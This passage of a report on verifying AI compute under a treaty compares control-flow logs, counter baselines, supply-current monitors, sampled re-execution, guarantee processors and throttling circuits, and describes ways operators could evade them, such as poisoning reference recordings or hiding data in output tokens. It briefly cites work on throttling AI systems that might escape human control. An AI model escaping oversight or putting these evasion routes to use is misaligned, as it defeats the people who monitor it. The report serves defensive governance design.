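Logging in less detail can greatly reduce WarpGuard's overhead. In the md benchmark, the overhead was 9.3× when WarpGuard logged every block of instructions and 1.3× when it logged only function calls. Across the whole benchmark suite, it averaged 39.3× with full logging (range 2.4–128×) and 26.7× with function-call logging (1.2–113×). For eight small AI models, it ranged from 15.5× to 120× with full logging and from 1.9× to 6.9× with function-call logging. Most of the overhead comes from the general-purpose tools that insert the logging code, so dedicated hardware might reduce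 it a lot. Even the lower figures are currently too high for a data centre to run WarpGuard continuously.

WarpGuard assumes an outside attacker and trusts the operating system and driver, but a treaty operator controls both. The prototype's kernel fingerprint would also be too weak for a treaty. It uses a fast 64-bit hash that isn't designed to resist deliberate forgery. According to the method's description, the hash covers each instruction's position and operation code, so an operator might be able to change constants in a kernel without changing the fingerprint. Even a perfect log would not distinguish two models of the same design.

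*ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) compares performance counters with those from a reference run instead of following the code's path. Wave uses counters to test a claim about size, whereas ShadowScope uses them to test whether a kernel behaves as it did when it was known to be sound. It divides a program into segments, usually one per kernel, and compares each separately, so a delay in one doesn't make the rest look wrong.

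To mark the boundaries, the program launches small extra kernels that perform an unusual memory operation, which shows up in the counters. These markers can also carry the input size, which the checker uses to choose a reference. On two NVIDIA GPUs, the software version detected four kinds of attack, with detection rates of up to 100% and false-alarm rates as low as 0% under controlled conditions.

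Today's counters are slow to sample and reading them adds overhead, so Almusaddar and colleagues also designed new GPU circuits, which existing chips don't have. They estimate that the circuits would add an average of 4.6% to running time. ShadowScope also assumes that nobody can tamper with the counters and that the reference comes from a trusted run. The verifier would learn much of the model's architecture from the readings, but not its weights.

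### A recording of the declared work

An operator can't easily falsify a measurement that the verifier makes on the power cable. Kimpson tested this method on one H200 with a small language model of 168 million parameters. He recorded the current during declared work (prompt processing, token generation and idling) and trained a detector on those recordings alone. The detector scores each five-second window by how much it differs from the declared work, and raises an alarm when three of five consecutive windows score above a threshold.

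The model had no examples of training, but it flagged at least 99.9% of windows in each of five kinds of disguised training. During a test day, Kimpson hid 188 scored episodes of training inside ordinary inference, some only five seconds long. The monitor detected them all, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, nearly all of it idling. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but at that rate 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour.

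An alarm means only that the GPU did something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time that the GPU ran undeclared non-AI work. It also flagged a training run that discarded every update and so changed no model. Kimpson compares alarms to anomalies in nuclear inspections, which start an investigation but don't prove a violation.

The reference recording is the weak point, because the operator controls the chip while the verifier makes the recording. Kimpson sets the threshold so that 5% of the 340 windows of declared work, about 28 minutes, score above it. When he added 18 windows of training, or 90 seconds, training made up just over 5% of the recording and the threshold rose to the level of the training scores. Detection of the best-hidden run fell to zero. False alarms fell too, so the monitor appeared to be working well.

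A verifier can test the monitor by running known training on the chip. In this case, however, the monitor would have passed, because it still caught more than 99% of undisguised training. Kimpson recommends test cases as close to the declared work as a real evader would get. Inspectors should also witness the recording of the reference and spread it over several days, since a monitor using a reference from one short session flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

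The probe doesn't slow the GPU, and the verifier can't read weights or text from the current. But someone must know what the chip is running during the reference recording, otherwise the operator could include forbidden work in it. Kimpson didn't test an evader who adapts to the detector, or the diluted adapter training that was hardest to detect in earlier studies. A real operator would also declare many models under changing load, and nobody has measured how the reference would grow.

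### Running a sample again

All the methods so far compare the declared work with a hash, a path or a pattern. Re-execution tests the declaration more directly by repeating the computation. In the system that Cankaya proposes, this takes five steps:

1. Devices on the network links hash all the traffic entering and leaving a group of chips. Only the hashes go to the verifier.
2. The operator keeps the traffic itself and a manifest that says what each part of it was, such as the answer to a particular request.
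3. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the operator must send the matching data to sealed machines inside the data centre.
4. These machines check the data against the hashes, run the declared model on the recorded input and compare the outputs.
5. Machines that belong to different parties must agree before any result leaves the room. If nothing is wrong, the result could be just the hashes that the verifier picked.

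Because the hashes leave the site before the verifier chooses which requests to rerun, the operator can't rewrite an incriminating record afterwards. A small sample is enough to catch repeated cheating. Suppose a site handles 5 million requests a day and gives false declarations for one in a thousand. If the verifier reruns 5,000 random requests, or 0.1% of them, the chance of missing every false declaration is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Cankaya argues that an operator who must remain undetected is much easier to deter than one who doesn't care about being caught.

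The sealed machines hold the operator's weights and its users' text, so any leak would be serious. Cankaya proposes using at least three separate sets of machines, with the operator, the verifier and a third party each supplying a set it trusts. Simple devices manage the fast AI chips that do the rerunning, and give them the inputs but not the output the operator claimed, so a compromised chip can't just copy it. A verifier's machine could still leak one bit of information by deliberately reporting a fault, so the operator and the verifier would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

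*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a related scheme that places narrow-purpose hardware in data centres and allows privacy-preserving computations to run in one data centre that all sides have verified. It concludes that rules on data-centre AI could be verifiable within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Cankaya doubts that rivals can ever verify one complex chip to everyone's satisfaction, so he duplicates the checking machines.

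Re-execution is the only mechanism here that gives the checker the text as well as the computation. Software in the sealed room could therefore check the text for forbidden uses, and search old records again as it improves. It couldn't detect what people later do with the answers.

Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, but nobody has built the whole system. The design also suits inference better than training. A chatbot's traffic is mostly text, which fits through links that are fairly cheap to monitor. Chips in a training run exchange gradients over much faster links, so the verifier would have to treat a whole cluster as one group or monitor those links as well.

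A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* argues that an early defence doesn't need conclusive evidence about each workload and should rely mainly on workload classification as a warning system. The verifier could then use the classifier's alarms to choose which records to rerun, as long as it also picks some at random.

| Mechanism | What a successful check shows | Reported cost | What someone must see |
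|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation and a build check | The machine started the approved software | 6.73% longer median wait for the first token | Source code, unless both sides trust the builder |
| Control-flow log | Kernels started where allowed and followed permitted paths | 1.9–6.9× for small AI models with coarse logging | Compiled kernels and launch settings |
| Counters against a reference | Each segment did about the expected work | 4.6% in proposed circuits | Counter readings, which reveal architecture |
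| Supply current | The GPU did nothing unlike the recorded work | No slowdown, but probes and several recording sessions | The declared work during the recordings |
| Re-execution | The declared model and input give the recorded output | Target below 10% of hardware cost | Weights and user text, inside sealed machines |

### Kernels that change every week

One objection is that no list of approved software could keep up with the code AI companies run. Attention kernels for Blackwell changed substantially twice in 2026, and PyTorch's compiler generates nearly all its kernels from scratch. Lindenmeier and colleagues exclude kernels compiled during a run, because WarpGuard needs its map of the code in advance. Each software update could also change the supply current, which would require new recordings.

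Reproducible builds make this more manageable, because a machine can rebuild and approve a new version once people have reviewed the changes. For kernels that a compiler generates at run time, the operator could include the compiler in the attested software, so that the verifier approves the compiler instead of each kernel. Re-execution avoids most of the problem. The declared model should give nearly the same output with any correct kernels, so the verifier can use its own kernels without seeing the operator's.

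### Results that differ between runs

Rerunning a computation doesn't always give the same numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. If a computer keeps three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 disappears in rounding. But 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Each number in Q is a sum of 4,096 products, and different kernels and chips add them in different orders. The differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely, and every later token may then differ.

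One solution is to fix the order of operations. Cankaya cites Verde, which does this and uses 32-bit arithmetic to get identical results on several types of NVIDIA GPU. But 32-bit numbers use twice the memory of the 16-bit numbers that operators often use, and a fixed order prevents some optimisations.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a statistical test of whether a permitted computation predicts the recorded output well, instead of requiring an exact match. The verifier can feed that computation the tokens the operator's chip produced, so one early difference doesn't make later predictions diverge. The part the computation can't predict sets an upper limit on how much secret information the operator could have hidden in the output.

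A rough calculation shows how tight this limit can be. Suppose the rerun predicts each token with 99% confidence and leaves one alternative for the other 1%. An operator who swaps tokens at that rate can hide at most

−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits per token.

A group of 128 chips that produces 128,000 tokens a second could then leak about 1.3 kilobytes a second. Sending the 200 gigabytes of gradients for one training step of a 100-billion-weight model would take almost five years at that rate. Small adapters are again the hardest case, because an adapter with 131,072 numbers for each of 32 layers takes up only 8.4 megabytes, which the group could send out in under two hours.

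### Programs that can run anything

An accurate hash of the declared program is little help if the program is too flexible. A Python interpreter will run whatever code it receives, and one inference program can serve thousands of different models. An operator could truthfully declare such a program and then use it for forbidden work.

The attested software therefore has to be narrow. Gloria Z recommends a minimal image without a command shell, remote login or a package manager, so that an administrator cannot add code. She also describes how the company Tinfoil includes a configuration file in the launch measurement and has a small start-up program enforce it. For AI, the configuration should include hashes of all the weights, both W and any adapters.

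This works best for a finished model that rarely changes. Reinforcement learning keeps changing the weights in the inference chips, so a single fixed hash can't cover them. The operator could commit to a hash of each new version, and the verifier could then rerun a randomly chosen update to check that it follows from the previous version. Research clusters are even harder to check, because engineers need to run code that nobody has reviewed. A treaty might have to limit the number of chips in such clusters instead of checking what they run.

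### Chips and work that nobody declared

Checking a declaration cannot reveal a data centre that the operator left out of it. Verifiers would need other evidence to find one, such as chip sales, power use or intelligence gathering. Only a few companies make AI chips, so tracking the chips from the factory is a good starting point.

Undeclared work on a declared chip is a separate problem. Gloria Z notes that an operator could attest one virtual machine and start a second, unmonitored one on the same hardware, and the first attestation would still be correct. In her example, a site has 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. Unrecorded work using 1% of that capacity would take about 100 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict limit in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

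A verifier can narrow this gap with a memory test like the one Monfared and colleagues tried on an H100. Cankaya suggests filling all of a machine's memory with random data, which leaves no room for another model but also stops the chip's normal work during the test. Filling the main memory of a whole group of chips would take tens of minutes, and filling its disks would take hours.

Power readings can cover the time between tests, but they still leave room for too much hidden computing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham found that, on favourable assumptions, rerunning the declared work helped reduce the computing an A100 could hide to about 6% of its capacity. At the site in Gloria Z's example, 6% would be enough for 10²⁴ operations in about 19 days. Cankaya's network devices would make hidden work less useful, because the results of that work would have to leave the group of chips through a link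 the verifier is monitoring.

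## Whether silicon, firmware or driver should interpret

Whether a verifier classifies workloads or checks declarations, something has to turn readings into a conclusion such as "this chip is training a model". This could happen in the driver on the host computer, in firmware on the chip's small management processors, in fixed circuits in the silicon, or on a separate security processor next to the chip. A current probe makes this choice unnecessary, because the verifier owns both the probe and the computer that interprets its recordings. Gargiulo and Kulp designed theirs for cases where the operator keeps full control of the GPU. But a recording of the current contains far less information than the chip's own counters and memory.

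### Five tests for four places

The choice between silicon, firmware and driver depends on what information is available in each, who can alter the interpreting code, and how that code keeps up with changes in AI software. It also depends on how much other code the verifier has to trust and whether two rival states can both inspect the result.

| | Driver | Firmware on the chip | Silicon | Separate processor |
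|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information available | Kernel handles, launch parameters, memory allocations | Potentially all of the chip's state, but no kernel launches as shipped | Instructions, number formats, addresses, event counts | Whatever passes through its connections |
| Who can alter it | The operator | The manufacturer | Nobody after manufacture | Whoever holds the signing keys |
| Updates | At any time | Signed by the manufacturer | Next chip generation | Signed by the agreed parties |
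| What the verifier must trust | The driver and the whole operating-system kernel | Many megabytes of compiled code | A few circuits and the company that made them | A small program, a small processor and its connections |
| Inspection by rivals | Easy to read, hard to prove that it is what runs | Hard, because the code is proprietary | Hard, and needs scans of sample chips | Possible if the design is public |

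The driver is unsuitable when the suspect is the operator, as under a treaty, because a company or state that owns its data centre controls all the host software. Rahman and Tajdari also consider a cloud tenant, which rents chips and controls its own programs but not the host's operating system. A cloud company could check a tenant's work in host software that the tenant can't change.

A trusted execution environment on the host can show which software it loaded. But Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that this doesn't stop a developer from running other software without checks. They think software checks may be enough for domestic regulation, where a major effort to defeat them would be hard to hide.

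Firmware is harder to replace because the chip checks its signature. Chips with rollback protection also refuse versions below a minimum number stored in secure memory, which stops an operator from reinstalling a version with a known flaw. Petrie and Aarne report that an NVIDIA GPU contains 10 to 40 small processor cores, and that the GSP, the main management processor, can read everything on the chip. NVIDIA could therefore turn the GSP into a monitor with an update. But only NVIDIA can sign that update, and a rival state would struggle to inspect the result. One batch of GSP firmware that NVIDIA published for Linux came to 62 megabytes of compiled files. An attacker with the right equipment can also defeat secure boot by disturbing the chip's power supply during the signature check, which makes the chip accept the wrong firmware.

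An operator can't rewrite a chip's circuits, but neither can anyone else, and new circuits take years to spread, while kernels can change within months. Petrie and Aarne guess that adding a feature to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years. Figures from Epoch AI, a research institute, suggest that older chips would then remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. On these estimates, if manufacturers started in October 2026, chips with the new circuits would replace older ones in frontier work between mid-2030 and the autumn of 2034.

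So the more information a layer has about what a program means, the easier it is for an operator to replace. This conflict is a little less severe than it looks, because the driver gets this information from the operator, and the verifier could ask the operator directly.

### The Ethereum limiter

NVIDIA has already sold GPUs that detected one kind of work and slowed it down. In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying so many graphics cards that video-game players couldn't get them. Miners repeat a public calculation many times in the hope of earning new coins, and the main coin mined on GPUs was Ethereum. Smith and Cutress (2021), in *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*, reported that one RTX 3090 could earn about $15 a day. NVIDIA announced that the driver for its next card, the RTX 3060, would detect the Ethereum calculation and halve its speed.

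Smith and Cutress doubted that the limiter would last, because miners would only need to modify one driver to remove it from every RTX 3060. Miners also had a strong incentive to do so, because a card half as fast as the RTX 3090 would earn about $7.50 a day and the limiter would cost its owner $3.75 of that, or $37,500 a day for a business with 10,000 such cards. NVIDIA could not limit cards it had already sold, since their owners could keep the old drivers.

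NVIDIA replied that the limiter was more than a driver feature. It told PC Gamer that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the silicon and the BIOS (the card's firmware) prevented users from removing the limiter (*Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*). NVIDIA also said that going back to an older driver would not restore full speed, according to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked via beta driver*.

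The limiter worked for less than a month before NVIDIA accidentally released a beta driver without the full limiter code in March 2021, which let some cards mine at full speed. NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* found copies on many other websites. The article also questioned how a driver alone could defeat a scheme that was supposed to involve the silicon and the BIOS. Most likely, the handshake accepted the driver because it really came from NVIDIA, and did not check what the driver did.

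NVIDIA fixed this only for new cards, so cards already in use could still run the faulty driver. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, reported that cards shipped from mid-May would require a newer driver. He guessed that NVIDIA had set one-time fuses to make these chips reject the old BIOS, so that the new BIOS could reject old drivers and the driver could apply the limit. Smith thought the limiter had otherwise largely held up, partly because NVIDIA combined several checks, including some on how the owner had installed the card.

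The limit did not hold up indefinitely. By May 2022, makers of mining software were advertising full speed on most of the limited cards. The contest ended that September for an unrelated reason, when Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining.

### From a mining algorithm to "training"

Ethereum mining was unusually easy to detect because every miner had to compute exactly the same function, or the rest of the network would reject the result. A reader commenting on Smith and Cutress's article noted that changing the algorithm would split the coin in two, which everyone would notice. The algorithm was therefore close to a robust signature, a feature that an evader can't change without ruining the result.

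Training has no fixed algorithm, and its result doesn't have to match anyone else's. It only has to be a useful model.

In another comment on the article, Billy Tallis compared the limiter with locks on overclocking (running a processor above its rated speed). Firmware can measure a processor's speed directly, but he argued that the hard part of a mining limiter is deciding when it should apply. A ban on training raises a similar difficulty, whereas a cap on operations is more like the overclocking lock.

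A treaty would also have some advantages that NVIDIA lacked. NVIDIA couldn't inspect the cards it had sold all over the world, but inspectors could visit the comparatively few data centres that matter. The limiter had to prevent mining, whereas a verifier may only need a reliable record. If each card had signed a statement of its driver version, there would have been evidence of which owners took advantage of NVIDIA's mistake.

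The other half of NVIDIA's plan was a separate range of cards for miners, without video outputs. Smith and Cutress expected this to have a more lasting effect than the limiter, since NVIDIA could then control how many chips went to miners and other buyers without having to recognise their software. Limits on how chips connect to each other also work without recognising software.

### A processor beside the chip

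The most developed proposal for a separate processor is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor", a small computer with a public design that sits between the chip and the outside world. If someone opens the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can also permanently disable the AI chip. A regulator, a group of states or the chip's owner could set the rules that the guarantee processor applies.

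A guarantee processor that only monitors from a spare slot might receive false data. Petrie and Aarne therefore prefer a version called the interlock, which sits on the path that data must take into and out of the chip and can treat the chip as a black box. The interlock would also encrypt data leaving the enclosure, which takes more computation the closer the interlock sits to the arithmetic units. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte. On an H100, encrypting the traffic to the host (128 gigabytes a second) would take the equivalent of about 0.5% of the chip's computing capacity. Encrypting the fast links between chips would take about 3%, and encrypting all traffic to main memory about 11%.

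For chips that already exist, Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing the network card, which handles traffic between machines. Data-centre companies already fit their own network cards, so this might not require NVIDIA's help. But the host sends kernel launches to the GPU by a different route, so a network card would not automatically receive them.

The interlock could measure a training run without classifying anything. Each guarantee processor counts its own chip's operations and sends its records along with any data. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the processors passed on only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and count its own operations twice. So each processor keeps a list with the highest count it has received for each chip. A's list then has 2,000 for A and 1,000 for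 B, which add up to the correct 3,000. For a cluster of a million chips, the list takes about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes the chips exchange.

This would count operations that a classifier would miss. In the reinforcement-learning example, the total would include the operations of the 900 chips that only generate attempts, because their attempts reach the chips that update the weights.

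However, the total would not match the European Commission's way of counting. It covers every operation a chip has performed since it was last switched on, including safety tests, which the Commission excludes. It may also miss work on results the chip never sends, such as failed attempts at generating training text, though the Commission counts text that a company throws away.

An operator could also stop a run, save the half-trained weights, and load them into a "new" run as outside data. Petrie and Aarne propose that either an auditor approves outside data or the interlock accepts it only after a delay. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a delay of three months, they calculate that reaching 10²⁷ operations would take at least 30 months.

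For rules that depend on more than a total, developers could declare each operation, and the guarantee processor could recompute a random part of the results. Petrie and Aarne want it to be powerful enough to repeat the work of one of a Blackwell chip's 192 streaming multiprocessors, or about 0.5% of the total. The random-vector shortcut for matrix multiplication needs only about a thousandth of the original arithmetic, so the processor could in principle check every multiplication. Moving the data would be harder. Checking Q = XW means reading about 67 megabytes, and an H100 at peak speed could perform about 14,400 multiplications of this size per second. Checking all of them would require reading nearly a terabyte per second, about a third of the chip's memory bandwidth. Checking a random 1% would require about 10 gigabytes per second, which an ordinary connection to the host could carry.

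### Readings from inside the chip

A more modest design would protect only the readings and the classifier. Rahman and Tajdari's detection rates assume that the operator can't forge the chip's telemetry, and they list three things that hardware would have to provide:

- a way to read the counters that the operator can't tamper with, for example through a protected program in the chip's firmware
- a signed channel to the verifier, with protection against replaying old readings
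- secure boot for the monitoring software, so that the operator can't install a classifier that labels everything "inference".

They conclude that their classifier turns a machine learning question into a hardware security question. This is true for large training runs on many chips but too optimistic for adapters, where the classifier itself is still weak against an informed evader.

A chip could also provide far more than nine readings a second. McDougall and colleagues designed the Introspection Processing Unit (IPU) for this purpose. An IPU is a tiny processor core built into the chip next to one component, such as part of a streaming multiprocessor. The chip's designers connect it to up to 32 signals from that component. Engineers can load new analysis programs throughout the chip's life, but the IPU runs only those with a valid signature. One program could, for example, sort a tensor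 core's outputs into 1,024 ranges and send the counts to the host every million clock cycles. In the team's prototype design, an IPU took up less than 1% of the area and used under 25 milliwatts.

An IPU comes close to combining the strengths of silicon and software, because the operator can't move the wires and the signers can change the program. But McDougall and colleagues built it for engineers tuning their own chips, and it would need several changes for use in a treaty. The host computer controls when an IPU runs, so an operator could pause it during forbidden work. An IPU also discards new data while it is busy, because it must never slow the chip down. Losing some data is acceptable for spotting patterns, but a compute cap needs a total that nobody can reduce by overloading the counter. A simple fixed counter that never skips an event would be better for a cap.

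The signing keys belong to the chip's designer, who can allow no outside programs, allow them after reviewing the source code, or allow any from approved developers. A verifier from a rival state would want a say in that decision.

### Slowing a chip down

Some researchers want the hardware to act on a conclusion as well as report it. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) proposes circuits that limit a chip's memory system while it runs. Ma and Forzani were mainly concerned with AI systems that might escape human control, but the same circuits could also serve a treaty.

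They chose four controls: the size of the large on-chip cache, the delay before it responds, the rate at which it responds, and the number of simultaneous accesses to the small memory in each multiprocessor. Each needs at most about 10,000 flip-flops, which are circuits that store one bit. In a simulated A100, cutting the cache to an eighth of its size reduced the speed of prompt processing by 80% and of token generation by only 3%. Multiplying the cache's delay by eight reduced the speed of token generation by 80% and of prompt processing by only 3%. The slowest control took about 80,000 clock cycles to take full effect, which is about 57 microseconds at the A100's clock speed of 1,410 MHz. The paper gives 50 milliseconds, apparently by mistake.

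The controls can therefore single out one phase of inference, but probably not training. Training multiplies large matrices much as prompt processing does, so a smaller cache would probably slow both. Somebody also has to decide that a chip is doing forbidden work before the controls are triggered. Ma and Forzani treat detection as a separate problem and require only that the triggering signal has the same protection as the controls. Rahman and Tajdari cite a paper for the 2026 International Symposium on Computer Architecture, *Differential Architecture*, about hardware that limits the performance of targeted applications. They suggest that a reliable classifier could trigger such limits automatically.

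At current error rates, automatic triggers would mostly penalize honest operators. In the earlier example of 100,000 chips, about three in four alarms were false. Halving the speed of the 3,030 wrongly flagged chips would directly waste 1.5% of total capacity. The full loss would be larger, because one slow chip delays every other chip working on the same job. If false alarms were spread at random, about 22% of eight-chip machines would contain at least one wrongly flagged chip. In practice, false alarms would probably cluster around particular software, so a few companies would suffer most of the losses.

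Ma and Forzani suggest handling uncertainty with a gradual limit. A chip that looks slightly suspicious could lose 10% of its speed and a very suspicious one 80%. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier already gives a probability of training, which could set the size of the cut. A gradual limit reduces the harm from each mistake, but it also weakens the effect on a real violator. A run of 10²⁵ operations on 10,000 H100s takes about 12 days at peak speed and would take about two months with an 80% cut. The delay might give inspectors time to arrive, but it would not by itself stop a government that wanted the model.

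### Confidential computing switches the monitors off

Chipmakers have achieved part of the secrecy of confidential computing by disabling the tools a verifier would want. McDougall and colleagues note that the secure mode on NVIDIA's Hopper chips turns off monitoring, and they expect chips in untrusted places to disable IPUs as well. According to Petrie and Aarne, NVIDIA's implementation in 2025 also blocked other devices from reading the GPU's memory directly. A guarantee processor in a spare slot would then be unable to read that memory.

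These restrictions are reasonable, because performance counters reveal a model's architecture and a customer who pays for confidentiality doesn't want the cloud company to read them. But a verifier can't use both attestation and counters on the same chip at the same time, since attesting a confidential virtual machine together with its GPU requires the secure mode, and reading the counters requires turning it off.

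A treaty could ban the secure mode, but banks, hospitals and AI companies use confidential computing to protect their secrets. A ban would also expose the weights to theft, which none of the parties should want.

A better solution is to let a program inside the protected area read everything and report only a few bits, as RealmEye does for Arm's confidential virtual machines. Chipmakers would have to build the same thing for accelerators, with counters that only the approved program can read.

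The operator would still worry that the program might leak model weights through those few bits, so the report's format would have to be fixed in advance. Suppose each of 10,000 chips reports one bit an hour. Even if every bit carried stolen data, the site would leak 30 kilobytes a day, and a 200-gigabyte model would take about 18,000 years. An 8.4-megabyte adapter would take only 280 days, so a cautious operator might insist on one bit a day for the whole site.

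### Silicon that measures and code that interprets

The best arrangement divides the work between the chip, a separate program and the driver. Fixed circuits on the chip count events, hash each kernel as it loads, and sign the results. The separate program interprets these records, and both sides can read it and replace it by agreement. The driver passes on the operator's declarations, which the program treats as claims to check. Livewire divided the work in a similar way in 2003. Its hypervisor provided access to the guest, and a replaceable library held the knowledge about Linux.

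For the query multiplication, the signed record might show that a kernel with a certain hash executed 1,048,576 tensor-core instructions in 16-bit format, read 50 megabytes and wrote 17. None of this refers to layers or training. The operator declares that the kernel was the query multiplication in layer 17 of an approved model. The interpreting program calculates that this should take 34 billion multiply-and-add operations, which matches the instruction count. If a new compiler merges the multiplication with adjacent operations, the circuits can stay the same and only the program needs an update.

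The records could be large. Petrie and Aarne assume about 10 kernels per second and one kilobyte for each, or a gigabyte per second for 100,000 chips. Token generation can launch many more kernels. A model with 32 layers, 20 kernels per layer and 20 forward passes a second launches 12,800 kernels a second, which produces nearly 13 megabytes of records a second on each chip. The chip doesn't have to store them, because it can combine each record with a running hash, as a computer does during attestation, and sign the hash once a minute. The operator keeps the full records on ordinary disks and can't alter them later without changing the hash.

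Continuous records also capture brief violations. Kimpson used continuous recordings because an evader may start and stop a violation within a period of declared work. A better interpreter could analyze old records years later, so an operator would have to evade future versions as well as the current one.

A rival state could still object that the measuring circuits are part of a chip that NVIDIA designs in secret. A hidden flaw might make them undercount for NVIDIA's friends. Petrie and Aarne suggest making the security block's design public and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. They also suggest using several interpreting processors from different manufacturers and acting on the majority's answer. Neither measure proves that the rest of the chip sends accurate signals to the counters. A verifier could compare the counts with its own power readings, which would expose a large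 discrepancy but could miss a small one, because power readings always leave room for some undeclared work.

The hardware may also measure the wrong things, because designers choose the signals years before anyone knows what future AI software will look like, and an update can't add wiring for a signal they left out. The problem is smaller than it seems, though, because new kernels on an existing chip have to use that chip's instructions, number formats and memory. FlashAttention-4 replaced some of the chip's exponential operations with multiplications and additions, but counters that cover all the arithmetic units would still have recorded the work. Counters for total operations, memory traffic and traffic between chips are the safest choice because they don't depend on a theory of what training looks like.

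The update process may be the weakest point, as it was for the mining limiter, which one company's mistake disabled. FlexHEG devices would accept an update only if k of n named parties had signed it. A second signatory that tested NVIDIA's beta driver before signing might well have noticed that the limiter was missing.

Shared control creates a different danger. If an update needs k of n signatures, any n − k + 1 parties can block it by refusing to sign. If two rival states must both sign, neither can weaken the interpreter alone, but either can prevent a repair. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that a chip could stop working unless it installs an update about every three months. Together, these two rules would let one state shut down every chip under the treaty, including its rival's, by withholding its signature.

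Petrie and Aarne allow different kinds of update to require different numbers of signatures, so renewing the existing version could require one signature and changing the rules could require both. If the treaty only requires evidence, the chips would not have to stop, and an outdated interpreter would just count as a warning sign.

Both sides can inspect the interpreting program only if it stays reasonably simple. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a language model running on the device could search the records for disguised work. It might find tricks that a fixed set of rules would miss, but inspectors couldn't predict from its weights what it would flag. The model would be better used to pick records for a closer check by simpler code or by people. If that check wrongly flags an honest operator, Petrie and Aarne suggest that the operator could clear itself without revealing its real work by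 showing that a small, harmless program triggers the same alarm.

The operator also has the hardware in its building, so someone may try to extract a signing key. In April 2025 only four devices had the highest rating under the US government's standard for tamper protection, and Petrie and Aarne were unsure whether any would withstand an attack by a state. An enclosure for an AI chip must also let up to 1,200 watts of heat escape. If the treaty only requires evidence, seals that show signs of tampering may be enough, because an operator would have to defeat them on thousands of chips without inspectors noticing.

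Firmware could be used while the new circuits are in development. NVIDIA could change the GSP's software to sign counter readings on chips that data centres already own, and an outside program could interpret them. A regulator in the United States might accept NVIDIA's signature. China probably would not, but it could compare the signed readings with measurements from its own electrical current probe.
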